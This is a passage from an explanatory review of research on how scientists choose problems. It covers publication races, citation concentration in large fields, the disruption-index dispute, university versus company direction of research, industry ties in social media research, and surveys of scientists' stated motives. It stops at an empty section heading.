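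Rivals may also catch each other's errors. In structural biology, later papers on a protein mostly confirm the first, and later work recovered most of the quality lost to racing. But improving a structure usually means repeating the experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure probably overstates the cost of racing, because it counts every repeated structure, including many that were no better than the original.

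They give the example of a biologist who could produce a good protein structure in a year or a rough one in six months. If she rushes, someone else may need another full year to produce the good one. The rough version may be enough for a scientist to understand what the protein does, and that scientist benefits from having it six months sooner. A company designing a drug usually needs the better version and would get it six months later than if she had taken her time.

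Scientists can also check for errors without racing. Once a result is public, they can judge whether anyone is likely to build on it and repeat only the experiments that matter. Racing teams duplicate the work before they know whether it needs checking.

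## How large fields fix attention on established papers

Scientists can't build on a result, or check it, unless they notice it. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, a scientist could read every abstract at a rate of three a day. If the field published 100,000, she would need to read about 270 a day. She would have to ignore most of them, and would probably keep up with the papers that everyone else knows.

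Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied how a field's canon, the small set of papers it cites most year after year, changes as the field grows. They used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, which the commercial database Web of Science sorts into 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers it published each year.

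They expected a field's growth to keep attention on established papers in two ways. First, overloaded readers and reviewers would start judging each new paper by its relation to papers they already know, rather than on its merits. A paper that fits nothing familiar would then be harder to publish and less likely to find readers. Authors would respond by tying their work to famous papers, and might give up on ideas they couldn't tie to any.

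The other mechanism concerns how a paper becomes known. Usually a few people cite it, then some of their readers find it and cite it in turn. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. A grain that lands after the pile has settled can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when grains fall too fast, small slides run into each other and none gets far. Similarly, many new ideas arriving at once may prevent any one of them from gaining attention across the field.

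### What happens as fields grow

The ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the rankings of each field's 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years. The correlation between the two rankings rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

The leading papers also take more of the citations. In electrical and electronic engineering, citations were divided as follows:

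| Papers published that year | Share of top 0.1% | Share of top 1% | Share of bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

In the largest fields, the most-cited papers get about as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just outside the top 1% get about 17% fewer each year, so one cited 100 times this year would be cited about 39 times in the year five years from now.

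New papers in large fields rarely become some of the most cited. The papers that do reach the top 0.1% by citations take a median of nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans take this as a sign that papers in large fields no longer become famous by spreading gradually from reader to reader.

Chance may explain some of the stability in the rankings. If the leading papers in a small field each get about 16 citations a year, random variation of about four either way can easily reorder them. If those in a large field each get about 400, the typical variation is about 20, which is much smaller relative to the total. The large field's rankings would then be more stable even if its scientists were just as open to new work. But chance doesn't explain why the top papers' share of citations grows as the field grows, because random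 variation makes citations look more unequal in small fields, not large ones.

### Older fields and smaller subfields

Fields usually grow as they age, so age rather than size could be why attention stays on established papers. A young field may try many approaches, find a good one and then attract people because of it. The quality of the early papers would then explain both the field's stable canon and its size.

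Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, reply that size still matters after they account for the calendar year and for lasting differences between fields. With these controls, a field that grows tenfold has a rank correlation 0.09 higher, about the same effect as 15 years of ageing. That is roughly a third of the 0.25 or so implied by the main figures. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that a good canon makes a field grow, but they doubt that any early canon could be the best basis for research for many decades.

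A harder objection is that new ideas may thrive in the subfields of a field that looks stagnant as a whole. A field could grow from 1,000 papers a year to 100,000 by splitting into a hundred subfields, each with 1,000 papers a year and new ideas regularly replacing old ones. Few papers from any one subfield would reach the field's top 50. The list would mostly contain papers that all the subfields use, such as those on general methods, and it would hardly change.

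Chu and Evans respond that no method was yet precise enough to sort papers into subfields on this scale. They add that the database's subjects match real journals and departments, which set students' reading lists and decide on promotions. This is a good reason to think that fields influence careers, but it doesn't show that subfields are stagnant too.

### The dispute over disruption

Chu and Evans also found fewer "disruptive" papers in large fields. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. Its score is

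D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 to 1.

A paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 12 scores 4/20, or 0.2. With a longer reference list, the same paper could score lower. If three of the six papers in F cite one of the added references, F falls to 3 and B rises to 5. If another 30 papers cite only the added references, R rises to 42. The score is then −2/50, or −0.04, although the paper's content hasn't changed and the same eight papers cite it. If the database loses the reference list altogether, B and R are both zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.

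Chu and Evans estimate that 49% of papers score above zero in a field with 1,000 papers a year, 27% in a field with 10,000 and 13% in a field with 100,000. A later dispute about a similar result has made these figures harder to interpret. According to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the average score had fallen by around 90% between 1945 and 2010.

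Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline in papers' disruptiveness scores to missing references. A plotting error had hidden about 972,000 papers with a score of exactly 1. Excluding these papers almost eliminated the decline. In another database, 97% of papers with this score had no recorded references. They looked up 100 of these and found that 93 did cite earlier work. *Dimensions* (2023) reports that missing data left 13 million records in the Dimensions database without references, which inflated the number of high scores.

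Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the second database was the problem. About 20% of the works they could match there weren't research, and the entries included *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. When Park, Leahey and Funk ran the critics' statistical model on their original data, they still found a fall of 0.082 in papers' scores, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

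*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to claim only that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline, according to their university, VUB. Curry and Waltman write that the exchange did not settle the matter, and that doing so would have been easier if the Web of Science were open to everyone.

Longer reference lists are a problem even with perfect data, as the example above shows. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) compares two kinds of article from one journal, *PNAS*, that differed mainly in length. The longer articles had more references, which accounted for nearly all the difference in their disruption scores. The Economist reports that Alexander Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the data with this problem in mind and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues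 point out that other researchers have found declines without using citations, and have found increases in young fields such as AI, which a purely mechanical effect wouldn't produce.

Missing references probably explain part of the fall since 1945, but how much is still unclear. The results on disruption are therefore the weakest part of Chu and Evans's case. Reference lists grew longer over the same decades that fields grew, so the share of papers scoring above zero might have fallen even if scientists were as original as ever. Their results on rankings and citation shares don't depend on the disruption score.

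### Citing a famous paper and choosing a familiar problem

Scientists in a large field who keep citing the same papers may not be working on the same problems. The article that has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes how to measure small amounts of protein with a dye. A biologist might cite it whether she is studying the most popular protein in her field or one that nobody has studied before. Chu and Evans themselves say it would be hard to call molecular biology stagnant.

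Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) rejects the idea that methods papers could explain the whole pattern in physics. The most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* aren't about methods, and one of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a share of a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. But physicists who cite an established paper may still be working on something new. A physicist could cite Nakamura in her first sentence and then describe a material that nobody has tested.

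Chu and Evans's theory covers both what scientists cite and what they study. To satisfy overloaded reviewers, scientists can present an unusual project as an extension of famous work or choose a less unusual project. Both produce much the same list of references, but only the second changes which problems get studied.

Individual authors change their citation habits as their field grows. In electrical engineering, when the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%, so the change can't be due only to newcomers citing differently from veterans. However, this doesn't show that the veterans changed their research.

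Research may spread more evenly across topics while citations concentrate on established papers. Li, Yang and colleagues found that a topic ten times as large as another attracted fewer than ten times as many new papers. If that is right, the largest topics had a smaller share of new papers than of old ones. The neglect of little-known human genes is better evidence that scientists choose from a narrow range of problems, because it was measured by counting papers by subject. But it doesn't show that field size is the cause.

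### When an eminent scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied both topics and citations in much smaller areas of research. They started with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They took each paper that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and found similar work using the National Library of Medicine's formula for related articles. Each set of related articles counted as a subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields, averaging about 76 articles each at the time of the death.

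They compared these with 31,142 subfields built the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each comparison paper appeared in the same journal and year as a dead scientist's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two groups of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths.

After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The growth came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the scientist's established rivals. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed.

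These subfields are so narrow that an outsider may have come from a neighbouring one, and perhaps only outsiders with promising ideas entered. This could explain why newcomers do so well despite the pivot penalty.

The newcomers took up the subfield's central topics, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its earlier work. They were studying established problems without relying on established papers, whereas the biologist in the earlier example cites the famous protein method while studying an unknown protein. So citations can be a poor guide to which problems scientists choose.

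The scientists' papers were still available after their deaths, so the papers alone can't have kept outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the scientists had deliberately blocked outsiders. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH review panel, and another three had edited a journal. The researchers think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since entry rose more after the deaths of the most accomplished scientists. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% in subfields where the scientist had been cited more than the median, and by about 4% in the others.

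Grant money is another possible explanation. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 18% where the dead scientist had received more NIH funding than the median, and by only about 1% where they had received less. A well-funded scientist may be more intimidating, but their death may also free grant money for others working on the same problem. NIH grants linked to non-collaborators' work in these subfields rose by about 12%. Some newcomers may have been interested in the problem for years and entered only when they could get a grant.

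## University freedom and company direction

A university professor can usually move into a newly opened subfield without anyone's permission, although she may need a grant. In a company, the owners have the right to choose research problems and delegate it to managers, who can move a scientist from one disease to another even if she objects.

Many jobs fall between university freedom and company direction. A professor can refuse a company's sponsorship of her laboratory, but if she accepts, the contract limits what the money can pay for. The terms vary a lot. For the McGraw Center's *Public Universities Get an Education in Private Industry*, a reporter asked academic associations and people at more than a dozen universities, and none knew of any universal standards for such relationships. A scientist employed jointly by a university and a company may be free to choose problems only during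 the hours she works for the university.

Some companies also give researchers time to pursue their own interests. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) mention in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* that 3M and Google apparently let certain employees do this one day a week. But a company can withdraw that time when a deadline approaches, whereas a university would find it hard to start telling a tenured professor what to study.

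### Why freedom may suit early research

Aghion and colleagues built a model to work out when research is better done in a university and when in a company. In the model, a line of research is a series of stages, like the steps from discovering a protein to selling a drug, and it earns money only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can do the work most likely to move the line forward, or other work that she enjoys more or expects to bring more prestige. A university lets her choose, while a company makes her do the first kind. The company has to pay her more, because scientists accept lower salaries in return for freedom.

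Nobody knows in advance which work she will prefer, since she first has to study the results of the previous stage. Let α be the chance that she prefers the useful work, and p the chance that this work succeeds. The university pays her w. If she were certain to end up with the work she likes less, she would want z on top of that, so a company has to pay w + (1 − α)z. If completing the stage is worth V, the expected gains are

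university: αpV − w

company: pV − w − (1 − α)z.

The company does better whenever pV is greater than z.

Suppose a medical test is two stages away from the market and would be worth $800,000. The useful work succeeds half the time, and the scientist prefers that work half the time. The university pays the scientist $50,000 and z is $200,000, so the company pays $150,000, which is the university's pay plus half of z.

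In the second stage, a company has a 50% chance of earning $800,000, so its expected gain after paying the salary is $250,000. At a university, the scientist works on something else half the time, so the stage succeeds only a quarter of the time and the expected gain is $150,000. The second stage should therefore take place in a company.

Completing the first stage is then worth $250,000, because that is what the second stage is expected to earn. A company that ran the first stage would expect half of that minus $150,000, which is a loss of $25,000. A university would expect a quarter of it minus $50,000, which is a gain of $12,500. Of the four possible arrangements, only one is worth starting:

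| First stage | Second stage | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| University | Company | $12,500 |
| University | University | −$12,500 |
| Company | Company | −$25,000 |
| Company | University | −$75,000 |

Giving scientists freedom saves $100,000 in salary at either stage. A scientist who works on something else gives up a 50% chance of $800,000 at the second stage, but only a 50% chance of $250,000 at the first.

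Companies may also put too few people on an idea that they acquire too early. In one of the economists' examples, an idea must pass through eight stages to become a product, and the best plan is to keep the first three in a university. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance of getting a product falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, because the company pays higher salaries and so hires fewer scientists. However, the example favors universities by assuming that their scientists cost nothing.

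### What the result depends on

The size of the pay gap matters a great deal. A university can afford to start research that no company would start only if

α > university salary / company salary.

In the medical test example, α is a half and the ratio of salaries is a third. If university salaries were only 20% lower, roughly the discount Stern found for science-oriented jobs, α would have to be above 0.8, meaning that free scientists would have to choose the useful work more than four times in five without being told to. Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's estimate covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and that others might refuse company work at any salary. They add that companies also have to pay supervisors. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that the real salary gap is large enough.

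The model also assumes that scientists at the same stage tend to like the same work. If their tastes were unrelated, a university could hire twice as many people as a company and count on about half of them to choose the useful work. The better arrangement would then be whichever had the lower total salary bill.

The assumption that a manager knows which work is useful is more doubtful, especially for early research. In an extended version of the model, the manager has to make an effort to find out, and leaves the scientist alone if she fails. She has more reason to make the effort when a valuable product is close, so company scientists should lose freedom as a project nears the market. She also can't credibly promise not to interfere, because once she knows which experiments will be profitable, she can buy equipment that suits only those. University administrators don't share in the profits,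 so they have less reason to interfere.

The basic model treats the work that scientists prefer as worthless if it doesn't advance the current line of research. Aghion and colleagues also consider what happens if such work sometimes starts a new line. A company would ignore these new lines because they are too far from a product to justify the higher salaries it pays. An idea owned by a company should therefore lead to a narrower range of later research than the same idea in a university. As suggestive evidence, they cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core business. But a firm can stay in the same business and still study many different problems.

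### Patented mice

Laboratory mice offer better evidence on this prediction. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for altering mouse genes. Academics who wanted to use mice made with these techniques were supposed to sign a licence that required yearly progress reports, restricted sharing with colleagues and entitled DuPont to revenue from any resulting product. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH persuaded DuPont to drop these conditions for academics. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

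*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment. Its main comparison was with "knock-out" mice, which scientists make with the method Capecchi developed against his reviewers' advice. The University of Utah held a patent on the method but never enforced it. Scientists who use a type of mouse usually cite the paper that first described it, so the citations show roughly what people did with each mouse. The researchers found that easier access brought in new scientists and led to more varied research.

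An earlier draft, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), gives figures for 2,171 types of mice. Citations to the papers on DuPont's mice rose by 30% relative to the others, and citations from senior authors who had never cited the paper before rose by 38%. Keywords that were new for a given mouse became 26% more common, while familiar keywords did not. An archiving service assigns these keywords, so the change is unlikely to come just from scientists describing their work differently.

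The effects also differed between the two techniques. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, and after the agreement their citations in basic research journals more than doubled, though the exact size of this increase is uncertain because the sample included only 28 types of Cre-lox mice. Academics could already get Onco mice, but risked a legal dispute if they used them without a licence, particularly for applied work. For these mice, the increase came in applied journals, where citations rose by 57%.

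These results show that a company can narrow what academics study by controlling a tool they need. They don't show that a company's own scientists explore less, because the agreements applied to academics, who were free to choose their problems both before and after. They also don't show that patents are always a mistake. The 2016 paper found no fall in the creation of new mice, but DuPont had already paid for the techniques before the agreements. A company that expected to lose control of its next technique might not develop it.

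### Company ties in university laboratories

Company money can also influence professors who are free to choose their own research problems. *Research Choice and Finance in University Bioscience* (2009), based on a national survey, reports that public funding encouraged more basic research and private funding encouraged more applied research.

James Evans, who co-wrote the studies of caution in biomedical research, also studied company ties in plant science. He concluded that government money mostly supports refinements in busy areas, while companies pay for work in unexplored ones. "Governments reward replication; companies enable novelty," he says in *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010). According to AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*, a summary of an earlier version of his work, he expected companies to care little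 about theory. Academics who work with them would then have less reason to refine existing theories and would spread their efforts more thinly. He also warned that relying too much on companies could reduce deep theoretical understanding and careful confirmation of results.

This is compatible with the prediction that companies narrow research, because Evans studied academics with company partners, whereas the model is about scientists who have to follow a company's orders. A seed company might pay a professor to test an odd idea about drought because it doesn't care whether the idea fits current theory. If the idea worked, the company might then tell its own staff to develop one plant based on it and ignore everything else the discovery suggested. Companies may also look for professors who already do unusual work, in which case the money would not explain all the novelty.

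Other critics worry about scientists' aims, fearing that university research is becoming a way to make money instead of a public service. One version of this argument, which draws on Bourdieu, is that companies don't need to give orders because scientists adapt to the money and contacts that commerce offers, and in time problems with commercial promise come to seem the natural ones to study.

Barham and Foltz (2007) were more reassuring in *Patenting, Commercialization, and US Academic Research in the 21st Century*. They surveyed 1,822 life scientists at 125 American universities and concluded that the older model of open, federally funded research had survived the growth in patenting. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where both worked, 90% of the scientists held at most one patent. Barham and Foltz compare patents to lottery tickets because they rarely pay, which would give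 most biologists little reason to change their research in the hope of royalties.

The survey makes it unlikely that most biologists were seeking patents, but it is weaker evidence about which problems they chose. A biologist with no patents may still study a crop disease because a company funds work on it. A biologist may also hold several patents for reasons other than money, since Cohen and colleagues found that academics' reasons for patenting differ by field and include wanting to contribute to society.

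### Three routes of influence in social media research

A company can influence a field by assigning problems to its own employees, by supporting outside researchers who already work on problems that suit it, or by controlling data that researchers need. Social media platforms can do all three in research on social media, because they employ scientists, give grants and hold most of the data.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had worked for, received funding from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years for which the journals ask authors to disclose such ties. Only 20% of the papers contained any sign of a tie.

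The definition is broad enough to count a paper if just one co-author worked on an unrelated project with a Microsoft employee two years earlier. About 21% of the authors had a tie. If authors teamed up at random, about half of all three-author papers would include at least one author with a tie. The 49% figure therefore doesn't mean that companies directed half of the research.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups by their shared references and found that company ties varied by topic. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which often involves experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. A company might well prefer research into whether users' choices cause harm over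 research into whether its product does. The papers on misinformation received about half as many citations each as those on platforms, but there were nearly twice as many of them.

Assignment can explain only part of this pattern, because 8% of the papers had a company employee as an author. Selection could have a large effect even if no scientist changed topic. Suppose 50 researchers study users and 50 study platforms, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company supports 20 of the researchers who study users, and the support lets them publish twice as much, there will be 70 papers a year on users and 50 on platforms.

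A company that controls data can influence which problems researchers choose, even if they have never taken its money. If a platform releases records of which headlines people share, but not of how its algorithm ranks them, it becomes easier for any researcher to study the users than the algorithm.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed scientists' priorities or chose scientists whose priorities already suited them. Comparing what the same scientists studied before and after their first company tie would help distinguish the two. If they were already running experiments on false headlines, selection is the better explanation. Researchers could detect the influence of data access by studying scientists without company ties when a platform opens or closes its data, much as Murray and colleagues did with mice. The remedies differ too, since stricter disclosure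 rules would help readers spot selection but wouldn't give anyone the missing data.

### When company direction improves choices

Managers can sometimes correct poor choices that scientists make when free to pick their own problems. In the earlier example of ten scientists and two problems, competition for credit put too many people on the more valuable problem. A company that employed all ten and owned their discoveries would benefit from the total value, whoever got the credit, so it would choose the better split. If it ran many laboratories, it would also have a reason to let one build a time-saving tool for the others. These advantages shrink when rival companies race each other or secretly build the same tool.

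Commercial rewards might make university research more basic. *Commercial Incentives in Academia* (Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler, 2007) presents a model in which researchers who can profit from their ideas spend less time on research but may choose more basic projects. This possibility is theoretical, and the survey of university bioscientists suggests the opposite for private funding.

The case for company direction is also stronger if free scientists use their freedom poorly. A professor who would otherwise repeat her old experiments, or choose problems to impress her colleagues, may do more good under a manager who knows which experiment a new drug needs.

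But the manager will choose research that is valuable to the company. A treatment for a disease of poor people might save many lives but earn very little, so a manager who rejected it would be doing her job well. When the research is about the company's own product, she may also have a reason to avoid questions whose answers could hurt sales. The same concern applies to safety teams at AI companies. Company direction is most likely to improve the choice of problems when useful work is easy to recognise and the company profits from the same results that benefit everyone else, as in the final tests of a drug that most patients will be able to afford.

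## Whether scientists' stated reasons match their choices

Company scientists can usually say who picked their problem, but professors who are free to choose have to explain the choice themselves, and they may leave out the grant, adviser or equipment that made the problem available. Sociologists have collected such explanations since at least 1983, when Busch, Lacy and Sachs published a research note on agricultural scientists. Its title sensibly refers to "perceived criteria", because a survey can record only the criteria that scientists believe they use.

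### What scientists say when asked

Nelson (2024), in *The micro-dynamics of scientific choice*, surveyed 409 people who had published in major public administration and public policy journals. He used factor analysis, which looks for questions that tend to get high or low answers from the same people. If respondents who care about promotion also tend to care about prestige, for example, both answers may reflect one motive. Nelson found support for three motives: personal gain, societal importance and intellectual interest. These didn't closely match the criteria that philosophers and policy scholars think should guide research. Factor analysis doesn't show which motive matters most.

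In 2015, 318 accounting researchers at European universities rated 14 possible influences on their choice of topic from 1 to 5. Intellectual curiosity came first, with an average of 4.2. Already having data, knowing the usual methods and being likely to get published also rated highly, while the choices of colleagues or tutors seemed to matter little. The survey was meant to find out whether pressure to publish affects what people study. Respondents were sorted into four groups, and one group, about a quarter of the total, cared mainly about publishing quickly, so a good number of people will admit to an unflattering reason in an anonymous survey.

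In another survey, researchers chose between hypothetical collaborative projects instead of rating their motives. Academic excellence and career advancement, particularly through publications, influenced their choices most.

Academics also give more practical answers when a study isn't about their motives. *Anatomy of Scholarly Information Behavior Patterns* (2016) was mainly about how academics find papers and use social networks for researchers. Most of the participants in the United States and Qatar worked on projects that suited their expertise and the available funding. One would move to a related area if many people had already published on a topic. These participants were different people from the accounting researchers, so the wording of the questions may not explain the difference in answers.

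For *Choosing What to Study*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Weschenfelder (2025) interviewed 18 social scientists for about an hour each. Curiosity was a strong motive. Some regarded recognition as necessary for a career, while others said it didn't drive them at all. Many described a gap between the research they wanted to do and the research they did, which they attributed to a lack of time and funding and to their universities' incentives. The gap was widest for people early in their careers.

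In another study, doctoral students named much the same criteria for choosing a dissertation topic, but their accounts of how they chose their own topics showed that they didn't always apply those criteria.

### One sociologist's 96 publications

In *Four Mechanisms for Finding (and Being Found by) Research Problems*, the sociologist DiMaggio (2018) classified 96 of his own publications by how the research problem arose. About 46% grew out of the work he had just been doing, 32% arose unexpectedly, and 5% began as puzzles in his own life. Only 6% were problems that had stayed on his mind through several projects until he dealt with them, and these are the only ones he is willing to call choices. Almost 40% of the publications began with an invitation.

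He made the list because he didn't trust his memory. He points out that some people with brain injuries give elaborate and plausible explanations of their behaviour without knowing what caused it, and he thinks everyone does the same in autobiography. He gives two accounts of how he became a sociologist, which he considers equally plausible. In one, he took a research job in Nashville that let him study the music business. In the other, he sat in on a school class in Pennsylvania and noticed that the middle-class children seemed cleverer than they were.

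Publications on nagging problems received about two and a half times as many citations as those on problems that came out of the blue, after DiMaggio adjusted for differences such as the age of the publication. Invited work received about 40% fewer citations than other work. He takes this as support for doing what one feels is important. But only six publications fall into the nagging category, and he describes his most cited paper as something like one of them. He also classified his papers long after he knew which had succeeded, so he could easily have remembered a famous paper as the answer to a question that had bothered him for years.

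4gravitons' *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), written by a former researcher who now interviews scientists as a journalist, argues that most academics had less choice than people imagine. People applying for postdoctoral jobs looked for positions where they were qualified and might have useful contacts. Interest in the topic was "at best a distant third". He calls the scientists he interviews "by and large survivors". Those who landed on a topic by chance and loved it are still there to talk about their passion, but those who hated it may have left research.

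### Setting answers against behaviour

Xiang and colleagues note in their 2025 review that the mismatch between scientists' stated motives and their behaviour remains a gap in the research. This is partly because surveys and publication records mostly cover different people, so a survey of accountants, for example, can't be checked against the papers of biologists.

Stated reasons and publication records are also hard to compare because they may concern different levels of choice, such as the choice of a topic and the choice of projects within it. A biologist can truthfully say that curiosity drew her to nerve cells and then spend ten years repeating known experiments on them. Likewise, the mathematicians in the study by Li and colleagues may have followed their own interests to large topics.

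Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) ran the largest survey here, reported in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*. They emailed 130,785 professors at major American research universities, and 4,357 (3.3%) completed the survey. They asked "how risky do you think your current research projects are?", on a scale from 0 (very safe) to 10 (very risky), and how risky the professors' peers would consider the projects. The average across both questions was 4.4.

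That may seem high given that most published links between chemicals are repeats, but the professors may have been thinking of the risk of losing funding. Those who spent more of their time raising money rated their research as riskier. A biologist who repeats a known experiment could honestly call it risky if her salary depends on a grant that may not be renewed. Professors who said they took risks in their personal lives also rated their research as riskier, which may mean that they are bolder or only that they like to describe themselves as bold.

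The professors also said how often they intended their work for various audiences. On a scale from 0 (never or rarely) to 2 (most or all of the time), other academics averaged 1.79, policymakers 0.80, the general public 0.79 and businesses 0.51. This fits Bourdieu's picture of scientists who work for recognition from their competitors, but it also fits scientists who write for the people best able to use their results.

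To check whether people were answering carefully, Myers and colleagues compared some of the reported salaries with public records. About three quarters were within 30% of the public figure, which is reassuring given that the two may refer to different years. But people who report their salaries accurately may still be wrong about why they chose their research topics, and the survey didn't ask about those reasons.

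### What scientists say they would do with more freedom

The organisers of Fast Grants, which funded COVID-19 research early in the pandemic, later surveyed recipients about their other funding. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing money without constraints.

This is the most striking evidence that scientists aren't studying what they would like to. However, only 81 people answered, and all had sought money from a programme meant to avoid the delays of ordinary funding. They had also just shown that they were willing to work on something urgent. Another account of the survey describes the imagined funding as permanent as well as unconstrained. If so, some may have been responding to the prospect of never writing another grant application. Applying for grants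 took 57% of respondents more than a quarter of their working time. Changing their research "a lot" could also mean anything from studying a new disease to trying a bolder experiment on the same one.

The Howard Hughes investigators whom Azoulay and colleagues studied had nearly this much freedom, yet the keywords on their papers changed only modestly more than those of similar prize winners. Keywords may barely reflect changes that feel large to a scientist. But the comparison suggests that scientists who expect to change their research a lot would probably change it less than they think, perhaps because they would keep the same staff, skills and equipment.

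### Reasons for oneself and reasons for other people

Researchers surveyed management scholars about why they took up or left one topic, organisational decline, which includes company failure. Only 104 of 31,218 articles in 18 leading journals were about decline. The researchers emailed the 132 scholars who wrote them to ask why they had studied decline, why they "stopped doing so" and whether the topic was still interesting. Forty replied, and 37 of them said that it needed more research.

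These scholars usually gave intrinsic reasons for continuing to study failure and extrinsic reasons why people avoid it. They said that the subject is unattractive, that good data are hard to find, and that choosing it is risky for someone who needs tenure.

But nobody surveyed the scholars who had avoided the topic. All 40 respondents had published on decline, so they were explaining their own behaviour when they said why they had stayed with the topic, but mostly other people's when they said why it was neglected. People may attribute their own choices to interest and everyone else's to incentives. In his essay on choosing good problems, Alon is likewise describing other scientists when he worries about people who choose whatever will get them into valued journals.

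The respondents did mention some outside influences on their own choices. Some had taken up the topic during an American recession or to work with a particular professor, and a significant number dropped it when the economy recovered. The researchers also looked for changes of subject in the scholars' CVs, which can confirm that someone left a topic but not why.

### Three explanations for the gap

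Suppose Nadia, a biologist, says she studies protein A because it fascinates her. She doesn't mention that she can buy a good antibody for A but not for protein B, or that A is the protein her colleagues admire.

She may prefer B but have chosen A because it is the most interesting protein she has the tools to study. Or A may fascinate her because her work on it has gone well and won praise. Finally, her answer may leave out the deciding reason. She may have found both proteins about equally interesting and chosen A for the antibody, but said "it fascinates me" because that sounds better or because she never noticed how much the antibody mattered.

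These explanations make different predictions about what she will do if a company starts selling an antibody for B that is better and cheaper than the one for A:

| Explanation | Her interest in B beforehand | What she does | What she says afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste chooses within limits | Higher than in A | Moves to B | She had always wanted to study B |
| Rewards shape taste | Lower than in A | Stays with A unless B starts to win recognition | B has become more interesting |
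| Her answer leaves out a reason | About the same as in A | Moves to B | B fascinates her |

Suppose two scientists switch to problem B when the antibody for it becomes cheaper, and both give interest as the reason. One already wanted to study B but was held back by the price, while the other switched because of the price. An observer could easily confuse them without knowing how interested each was in B beforehand. The same problem affects the evidence that research on nuclear receptors rose when chemical tools became available, because nobody had asked the scientists beforehand which receptors they wanted to study.

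The Fast Grants survey and Weschenfelder's interviews fit the idea that scientists follow their taste within limits, since scientists described work they would do if they could. An experiment by the economist Carson and his co-authors, in which active biomedical researchers chose which proposals to fund, also fits this idea. The researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed, whereas funding agencies do not. Following their preferences would change the decision for about 10% of projects. But these researchers were choosing for other people, and a scientist may be happy to see someone else take a risk she would avoid herself.

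The best evidence that rewards shape taste comes from beginners, such as the engineering students who took a project for its funding and came to love it. The evidence for established scientists is much weaker. Many winners of the NIH's targeted grants later went back to their main interests, so the funding apparently didn't give them a lasting taste for the new topic. Myers's estimate that it takes a lot of money to change scientists' direction also suggests that rewards don't easily change their preferences, or their skills.

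It is very plausible that people leave out reasons, but this is hard to prove in any particular case. The accounting researchers gave little weight to their tutors' choices, although Xing and colleagues found that most scientists in three other fields work on at least one topic their mentors have published on. Accounting researchers may be more independent, or they may have left out their tutors' influence, or absorbed a tutor's interests so long ago that these had become their own.

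All three explanations can be true of one scientist. Nadia's adviser may have shaped her interest in proteins, the available tools may have limited which ones she could study, and she may have chosen last month's experiment because she had a chemical left over. For a funder, it matters which explanation is most common. If limits are the main explanation, asking scientists what they would do with more freedom is a good way to find neglected problems. If rewards have shaped their tastes, they will mostly ask to continue work that has already been rewarded.

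### A study that could tell them apart

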